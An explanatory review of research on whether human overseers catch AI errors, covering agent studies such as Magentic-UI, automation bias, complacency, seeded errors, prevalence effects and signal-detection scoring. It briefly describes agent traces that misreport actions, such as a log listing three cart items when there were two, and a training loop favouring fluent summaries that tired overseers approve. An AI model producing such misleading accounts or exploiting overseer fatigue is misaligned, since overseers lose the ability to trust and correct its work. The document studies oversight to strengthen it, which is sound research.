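# Testing whether human overseers notice AI errors: detection, confidence, effort and accessible interfaces

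## What a study of human oversight measures

In human oversight of AI, a person called the *overseer* checks what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and can accept, correct or stop it. The overseer works through an *oversight interface*, the screens, messages and controls that display the AI's work and take the overseer's response. Oversight interface studies test whether this checking works. Researchers show people AI outputs already known to be right or wrong, then record which errors people notice, how sure they are, and how long and how hard they look. The research belongs mostly to human-computer interaction and psychology, and many of its questions come from older work on pilots and plant operators. Much of it now concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as searching websites or rewriting software, with little direction along the way.

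A typical task comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve employees of a large technology firm worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The task was to find out how much a family of two adults and children aged five and two would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Participants had two other tasks running, to encourage them to leave the agent alone and come back. When they returned, they saw an amount of money, a short summary and a long record of steps, and had to decide whether to accept the answer. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the error.

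In two follow-up studies by the same team, participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and returned to find it finished. They only had to judge whether the result was correct.

### The parts of a study

Any such study needs an AI output for the overseer to judge. An agent's output usually comes with a *trace*, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that the agent shows the overseer. The trace is also AI output and can be wrong. In another of the Magentic-UI tasks, ordering a pizza, one participant added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

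Researchers also need to know where the output is wrong so that they can tell a correct catch from a needless objection. They can collect an AI system's real mistakes and verify them by hand, or they can insert mistakes themselves, called *seeded errors*, whose locations they already know. Many studies focus on *silent errors*, which trigger no warning, failed test or other visible sign. The estimated youth price is one example, because the final sum looked like any other sum.

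Deciding what counts as a correct answer is harder than it sounds. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed the agent's estimate each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price, or the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. In a recipe-collecting task, one participant saw that the agent had returned five of six recipes and decided that five were enough. A study that recorded only whether participants accepted the result would count this person as having missed the error.

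The interface determines what an overseer can see. For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a checklist of task requirements that showed a green check mark beside every requirement the agent's trace recorded as met, even where the trace was wrong. Any interface that relied on the agent's own account would have the same flaw. The interface also determines who can do the checking. Some people rely on *keyboard-only operation*, using an interface without a mouse or touch, by choice or because of disability. Others use a *screen reader*, software that turns what is on the screen into speech or braille. Most of the Magentic-UI participants who stated a preference favored the screenshots over the text, though one said that text explanations could be useful for screen readers.

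The overseer's verdict is the central measurement. In the last Magentic-UI study, participants answered yes or no to whether the result was correct, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and wrote down their reasons. Comparing verdicts with the truth gives two scores. The *detection rate*, or hit rate, is the share of erroneous outputs that the overseer flags as wrong, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs flagged as wrong. Neither score is enough to judge an overseer alone, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Researchers therefore separate *sensitivity* (written d′), how well someone tells erroneous outputs from correct ones, from the *criterion* (written c), how much evidence that person needs before calling an output wrong. Someone who rejects everything has an extremely low criterion and no sensitivity.

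Confidence ratings need their own scores. *Confidence calibration* is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination of confidence* is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A person who reports 75% confidence every time and is right three times in four has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so their ratings would not help identify which verdicts to check again.

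Finally, studies can measure checking through *telemetry*, the automatic record of behaviour in the interface, such as times, clicks, keystrokes and pages opened. *Latency* is the time between an output or request appearing and the overseer's response. Any measured duration depends on when the researchers stop timing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues stopped at the yes-or-no verdict in their last study, but in the one before it they included the time participants spent thinking aloud and filling in the response boxes.

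A study in which people review finished work covers only part of what overseers do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, twelve of them at a single company, and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which would lead them to miss errors that the tests don't catch.

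### Why presence does not show oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. They consider it effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a stricter standard than the presence of a "human in the loop", which legislators and AI companies often call for. Where oversight means catching errors, they say its success depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work.

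In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including their attention), and the intention to reduce the risk. Someone who can only observe, or whose stop button is broken, lacks the first. Error-detection studies provide evidence mainly about knowledge and attention. An overseer could score perfectly in one and still prevent no harm if their objections had no effect.

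Doubts about human monitors are much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, and observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring, because laboratory work on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are".

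Bainbridge also identified a problem that better attention would not solve. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the controller is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the controller's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall.

*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely after it has been working steadily. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, at a high or a low level, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes,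 people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Participants in newer studies who only have to judge AI outputs may well do better than they would at work, with other tasks to do.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a test of this tendency with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without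 one missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%, but still relied on it, so simple overtrust does not explain the result well. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can raise overall performance and still make people worse at catching the cases where it fails, which is why oversight studies report detection separately from overall accuracy.

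*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and makes it harsher. It argues that the way developers build and deploy current agents not only leaves overseers without support but also makes them worse at the job, a claim it sums up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must judge each step an agent proposes while pursuing their own goal. Repeated requests for permission produce approval fatigue, in which people stop attending to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. People who delegate work get less practice at it and lose the skill they need to spot mistakes.

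Approvals may also create a feedback loop. Developers often use approvals and other user behaviour to evaluate agents, and sometimes to train them. If tired overseers approve fluent summaries and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour fluent summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which overseers will then approve even more readily.

Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan under way. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Mitchell and her colleagues also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They answer that these help but are insufficient, since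 explanations can mislead and no display removes the fatigue of a long session. This reply seems stronger, and it fits the finding that the Magentic-UI checklist left accuracy almost unchanged.

The work is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from self-reports and from tasks such as essay writing, which are quite different from supervising an agent. Its central claim is also about change over time. A one-hour session can show that people miss errors, but to show that overseeing caused them to miss more, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over weeks or months, along with a comparison group that did the work without AI.

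One proposed remedy is also a measurement. Organisations could plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's ordinary output and treat a missed one as a sign that the overseer needs a break or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against a similar idea, artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting the system. Whether canaries have the same effect presumably depends on how often overseers encounter them.

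### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

A study of human oversight has to measure more than whether a person is present. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they checked, measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. *Behavioural oversight* is the visible actions people take to find evidence beyond the AI's first output, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running their own test. *Effective oversight* is whether the checking led them to identify and fix a seeded error. In the paper's experiment with a coding agent, participants were often highly confident while missing silent errors.

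In one programming task, the agent had to write a function that totals a gym member's charges by counting approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. The seeded error made the function ignore refunds as if they were cancellations, but the code still passed the automatic checks. An overseer might rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to review its own work and even test a cancelled charge. This visible activity could reasonably leave the overseer feeling thorough, but it might not expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

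People can also be active without thinking about what they are doing. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless when it consisted of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed. Another gave a first-hand description of complacency: they examined a system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others had chosen to check less because little was at stake, which can be a sensible use of time. Light checking becomes a problem when people misjudge which outputs need more.

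Conversely, a person who reads the code closely and spots the mistake may hardly touch the keyboard, and a log of clicks would make them look idle. Self-assessment can also miss differences in performance. Skitka's two groups reported equal effort, though one missed far more of the unprompted events.

Effective oversight in this sense requires a person to both detect the error and correct it. In the aquarium task, three people noticed that the agent had estimated the youth price, but none of them found the correct answer.

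## Designing the test: which errors, how many and for whom

To calculate a detection rate, whether the checker is a person or a program, researchers need to know how many errors there were, including the ones everybody missed. They rarely know this when the errors are an AI system's natural mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers examined the 316 problems it flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, so they knew that 83% of its flags were right, but not how many mistakes it had missed. To find out, they inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the program found 60% of them.

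### Choosing the errors

Seeding errors solves the counting problem, but it also lets researchers decide how hard the test is. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the planted two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A test with only four-point errors would have given nearly twice the detection rate of a test with only two-point errors.

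The kind of error matters too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Every reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did roughly as well on omissions as on objective errors. AI reviewers are easy to test, but they are a poor guide to which errors people will find hard to notice. Litvak adds that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

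Seeded documents can also contain errors that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* reports 263 confirmed mistakes, more than four per published paper. A reviewer who objects to something other than the seeded error may well be right, so scoring the objection as a false alarm could penalize the reviewer for finding a real error.

Planting several errors in one document saves money, but a glaring mistake might draw attention away from a subtle one. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers checked papers with four planted errors each. They detected 45% of errors when the worst of the other three was blatant and 50% when it was merely clear, a difference small enough to be chance. No paper had only one planted error, so the test couldn't show how well the reviewers detect an error on its own.

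Researchers also choose whether to use visible errors, silent errors or both. A visible error, such as a crash or a failed test, shows whether the overseer is paying attention and responds, while a silent error shows whether the overseer looks for evidence without a prompt. Dissanayake and colleagues included both kinds in their coding experiment, along with work that had no defect. Natural silent errors are more realistic than planted ones, but someone has to judge whether they are errors. For *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two raters classified 35 suspected silent failures in code that AI agents had repaired as real, partial or not a failure, and agreed on 28.

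### Establishing the right answer

For some tasks, specialists can settle what is correct. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) used 300 images of white blood cells that three specialists in blood disease had labelled as cancerous or not. It is harder to settle whether an agent's action is safe. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. (Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.) The paper concludes that there is no single true safety label. In a test built on such actions, some participants marked wrong will only have agreed with the minority of experts.

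Dropping the disputed items leaves the clearest cases, which probably raises the detection rate, and removes the cases where an overseer's judgement matters most. Researchers can instead keep these items and use them to study a different question. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students play clinicians and classify pictures of tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. Some pictures had equal numbers of each, so neither answer was correct. The researchers used these to see whether people leaned towards the mistakes an AI assistant had made earlier.

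An output can also be definitely wrong when the interface gives overseers no way to tell. For example, an agent might report the wrong price, and its trace might omit the page where it found the figure. An overseer who accepted the price would miss an error, but so would anyone else who relied on that screen. The accurate answer would be "cannot tell", and participants who can only answer yes or no have to guess. Before blaming participants for a miss, researchers need to confirm that a careful person with plenty of time could find the error from the interface.

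### Live agents, recordings and scripts

A live agent makes different mistakes for different people. Even the most common error in the aquarium task occurred in only half the attempts, so few people can be compared on any one mistake. A recording shows everyone the same run, but the overseer can't intervene in it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, mentions sandboxes and simulation as ways to test oversight. In a sandbox, an overseer could stop or redirect an agent without real consequences.

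Scripting the AI's answers gives researchers the most control. Vicente and Matute's "AI" was a set of prepared labels, wrong on 10 of 60 pictures and always on the same type, those with 40% dark cells. None of the errors came in the first ten trials, because people who see an AI fail early may stop trusting it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Their simulated AI was right about the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. This order suits a study of people who have come to rely on a tool, but it could easily produce a lower detection rate than the same errors in random order.

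### Experts, crowd workers and the workshop on grading

Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. When the AI's suggestions were correct, all three experience groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

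Experts are expensive, so studies that use them tend to be small. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. People and AI systems judged matched items, so neither had an easier set. A study this size can compare many kinds of error, which a study of 27 specialists cannot.

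People can know a subject without knowing how to oversee an AI system that works in it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with twelve people who had graded work in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and afterwards said it would be better to check a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, or those where a few points decided whether a student passed.

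The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. They wanted a clear account of their role and responsibilities, information about the AI's strengths, weaknesses and confidence, contact with other overseers, and a way to contribute something meaningful. Two of the four groups left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test because it would pull them back into grading. Many oversight experiments require that decision for every item, so they measure how well people judge outputs they have to look at, but not how people choose which outputs to look at in the first place.

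The workshops did not measure detection, and their twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, are a narrow sample. However, one participant who had looked for answers with too many points said they felt bad about lowering students' marks. An overseer like this might notice an error and leave it alone, which would count as a miss in a detection score.

### Time limits, order and warnings

A tight time limit, like the one in the grading workshop, makes complete checking impossible, so the study tests how people set priorities. Without a limit, a study comes closer to measuring what people can notice. The rushed version may be closer to ordinary work, since one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described becoming "more mindless" when in a hurry.

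*Counterbalancing* means varying the order or version of the materials between participants, so that a quirk of one version is not mistaken for a finding. Vicente and Matute told some students that mostly dark cells meant disease and told others the opposite. The versions should have been equivalent, but in the first experiment students made more errors when the AI wrongly called a healthy sample diseased than when it missed the disease. Two further experiments found no significant effect of the type of mistake. If everyone had used the same version, this difference would have distorted the error rates without the researchers noticing.

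Participants' expectations also affect how they check. Vicente and Matute told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. On the pictures where the AI was wrong, these groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The third group followed the AI's mistakes most often, yet it later gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when the true rate was 17%). Skitka's students had shown a similar pattern.

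Warnings don't fully protect people from AI errors. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, students who had both a warning and the AI made more errors than students who worked alone. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Still, most oversight experiments include an implicit warning, since asking people whether an output is correct suggests that it might not be, and people are often not asked this at work.

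### How rare the errors are

Researchers often put errors in half the items in a test, but real errors can be much rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of breast screening in North America, where about three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. When Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in visual search, cutting the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the effect, which studies cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found in radiologists and airport security officers.

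Epping and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students classified the blood cell images. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each block of trials. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the proportion rose, they missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, so they had become readier to call any cell cancerous.

Adding reviewers may not help. Suppose three people judge an image independently and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. If each person catches 48.9% of cancerous cells, a majority of three catches about 48.4%. The loss is tiny, but it grows with more votes, and the organisation has paid for three reviews. Epping and colleagues found this pattern at 10% prevalence, where misses increased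 as they added judgements.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence, or lose concentration. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 participants and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause.

These experiments used pictures, and an agent's trace is mostly text, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Evidence from software is suggestive, though it concerns experience with AI more than the rarity of errors. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Nobody established which approvals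 were mistakes, so some of the increase could be justified trust. Either way, an hour-long laboratory session would not reveal such a change.

The rarity of errors matters even if people's behaviour stays the same. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. If half of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with those rates would catch 220 errors and raise 50 false alarms. If only ten were wrong, they would catch about four and raise 99 false alarms. An overseer whose objections were so rarely correct might reasonably start to ignore their own doubts.

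### Planting test cases in real work

Organisations can make a test less artificial than a laboratory study by slipping cases with known answers into people's ordinary work, but these cases can change how people do the work. Epping and colleagues showed this in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. One image in three had a known answer, and users received feedback on it. The other images were unlabelled, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells throughout the experiment. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half the feedback images were cancerous, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

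Airports use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea by asking students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T on one ordinary screen in ten. Adding 50 test screens with a T to 250 ordinary ones improved detection on the ordinary screens without increasing false alarms. It also raised the overall share of screens with a T to 25%, and the researchers concluded from a later experiment that this apparent increase in targets, more than the feedback, produced the benefit.

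However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os but the test screens contained only one of the letters, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because students examined about as many items as before, but looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the tests. The *canaries* that Mitchell and colleagues propose might therefore help overseers notice the kind of error that is planted, but no other kind. Earlier results were less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

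*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) describes two experiments in which Duolingo used planted cases to measure how well proctors review AI flags on its remote exam, the Duolingo English Test. An AI model analyses how test takers type and flags those who seem to be copying text from elsewhere. A human proctor then watches the recording and accepts or rejects the flag. For each experiment, the researchers added fake flags to 170 sessions in which neither the AI nor proctors had found misconduct. The test takers already had certified scores, so the experiment could not harm them, and the proctors did not know it was happening.

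Proctors rejected 50% of the fake flags in the first experiment, in early 2025. Duolingo then removed "irregular typing patterns" from its guidelines' list of suspicious behaviour, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors to uphold a flag only if they saw something suspicious in the video. In the second experiment, in July 2025, proctors rejected 71% of the fake flags and 13% of the real ones, up from 9%. Nobody knows whether the additional rejections of real flags cleared innocent people or let cheats through, because no one had established which real flags were correct.

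The guidelines may not account for the whole improvement, since the two experiments took place months apart and used different sessions. The fake flags may also have been easier to reject than the AI's real mistakes. Duolingo placed them on ordinary sessions, most of which its model had scored as very unlikely to involve copying, whereas a session the model flags by mistake presumably looks more suspicious. Even so, the test measured people doing their normal job with no hint that they were being checked, which few laboratory studies do.

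### Why a detection rate does not transfer

Belzak and colleagues also broke the results down by the test taker's nationality. In the first experiment, proctors rejected 68% of fake flags on American, Canadian and French test takers, 40% on Indian test takers and 18% on Chinese test takers. Under the new guidelines, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had only 15 to 30 people, and the cause of the differences is unclear. But the AI signal, the instructions and the type of error were the same within each experiment, and the overall figure of 50% doesn't show how much the chance of catching a false accusation differed between groups.

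Detection also depends on what a person is looking for. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which people searched for specific objects and for anything belonging to a broad category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. An overseer told to check the total on an invoice has a different task from one told to look for "anything wrong" on the same invoice. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, detection varied between programming tasks too.

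How detectable an error is therefore depends on the error, the interface and the person together, as the framework by Gaube and colleagues implies. A company cannot assume that its own staff will match the detection rate in a published study. Comparisons within a study are more useful. If similar people check the same errors through two interfaces and one group catches more, the difference is evidence about the interfaces, even if both rates might be lower in real work.

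## Scoring whether errors were noticed

A yes-or-no verdict on an AI output has four possible outcomes. Flagging a wrong output is a *hit*, and accepting it is a *miss*. Flagging a correct output is a *false alarm*, and accepting it is a *correct acceptance*. (Psychologists call the last of these a correct rejection, because the person rejects the idea that an error is present.)

Suppose overseers make 200 judgements through each of two interfaces, 40 about wrong outputs and 160 about correct ones.

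| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 24 | 32 |
| Misses | 16 | 8 |
| False alarms | 16 | 48 |
| Correct acceptances | 144 | 112 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |

B looks better on detection and A on accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the outputs are correct. An overseer who accepted all 200 without reading them would catch no errors and still be 80% accurate, a higher score than B's.

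Counting only hits has the opposite flaw: it "rewards suspicion", as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They are developing a commercial exam in which candidates do realistic work with a live AI assistant. In its checking questions, candidates have to correct the errors and leave true statements alone, including some that look surprising. Gaube and colleagues similarly reserve the word *synergy* for oversight in which people intervene on errors and trust the output when it is sound.

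### Sensitivity and criterion

The formulas for sensitivity and the criterion come from *signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

Signal detection theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine, but wrong outputs produce more evidence on average. The amounts of evidence form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for wrong outputs. The overseer flags any output whose evidence exceeds a certain level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured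 in standard deviations. The criterion score, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the criterion.

Nobody can observe this evidence directly, but researchers can work out both distances from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Similarly, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Most spreadsheets have a function for calculating z.

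For interface A, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and c about 0.51. For interface B, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.3) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37 and c about −0.16. The value of c measures reluctance to object and is negative when people object readily. According to the theory, B's users catch more errors because they object more readily, not because they are better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. If A's users raised 48 false alarms, as B's do, the theory predicts they would catch about 34 errors, two more than B's users.

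A d′ value is hard to interpret by itself. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a formula for converting it into how often people would choose correctly if they saw one wrong and one correct output side by side and had to pick the wrong one. A's users would pick correctly about 86% of the time and B's about 83%.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually they have become less willing to reject items, and remedies for that would fail if they were losing the ability to see faults. A company might get interface B's detection rate by keeping interface A and telling people to object even when they are less sure there is an error. If people couldn't see the errors at all, that instruction would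 only produce more false alarms.

The formulas fail when someone catches every error or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual fix, called the *log-linear correction*, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong and correct outputs. Someone who catches 20 errors out of 20 then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* cites evidence that applying the correction to everyone gives less biased results than correcting only the extreme cases.

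The correction keeps the score finite but makes it depend on the length of the test. After correction, z(*H*) is 1.98 for someone who catches 20 out of 20 errors and 1.38 for someone who catches 5 out of 5.

Criterion scores are also hard to compare across papers because their definitions differ. Landy measures the criterion from the peak of the curve for the "nothing there" cases instead of from the midpoint between the two curves. In Landy's worked example, with 47 hits in 60 and 21 false alarms in 60, this gives a criterion of 0.385. The midpoint definition gives about −0.20 for the same data, so a reader who confused the two would mistake a bias towards saying yes for a bias towards saying no. The sign also depends on what the researchers call a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal to be detected, so a negative criterion (c) in that paper means a tendency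 to accept what the AI says.

### What the best criterion depends on

No criterion is best everywhere. An overseer should flag an output when the expected cost of accepting it is higher than the expected cost of objecting. Landy shows that this comes down to comparing two numbers. One is how much more likely the evidence would be if the output were wrong than if it were correct. The other is a threshold, β:

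β = (share of outputs that are correct / share that are wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Each cost here is the difference between the wrong verdict and the right verdict on the same output. The overseer should object when the first number exceeds β. In the model with two equal bell curves, this is the same as setting the criterion at

c = ln(β) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rare errors push the best criterion up, and costly misses push it down.

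In the example, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one. The best settings for overseers with interface A's sensitivity would be as follows.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 45% | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | −0.60 | 91% | 43% |

The first row also gives the highest possible accuracy, about 85%. An overseer who tried to be right as often as possible would therefore miss more than half of the errors.

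A direct comparison of the interfaces is simpler and doesn't assume bell curves. B avoids eight misses but adds 32 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of outputs were wrong and both groups kept the same miss and false-alarm rates, B would be better only if a miss were more than 99 times as bad. The rates would probably change, though, because of the prevalence effect.

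Landy notes that costs and odds conflict for airport screeners and radiologists. Missing a bomb or a cancer is disastrous, which calls for a low criterion, but both are rare, which calls for a high one. When odds or costs are uneven, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, possibly because they work with distorted probabilities. A gap between an overseer's criterion and the calculated best one is therefore normal and is not in itself evidence of carelessness.

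How readily people should accept AI advice depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the stakes. *Beyond AI advice* models people who form their own judgement before receiving the AI's. In this model, a neutral attitude to the advice works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. A tendency to accept the advice helps when the AI is more accurate, but can hurt when the person is more accurate.

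Organisations seldom have such precise figures for the harm each kind of error does, and a false alarm can do more than waste the time needed to check it, because colleagues may stop taking the overseer seriously. But any choice between A and B implies some view of how these harms compare, and reporting both error rates lets readers apply their own.

### Similar performance with different criteria

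Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the design of AI support changes how much evidence people require. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words that included misleading clues, and asked them to judge whether a theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but received no recommendation, a design the paper calls *hypothesis-driven*.

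Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people working without AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for those who received only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation, meaning that both groups needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, but its members took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their criterion.

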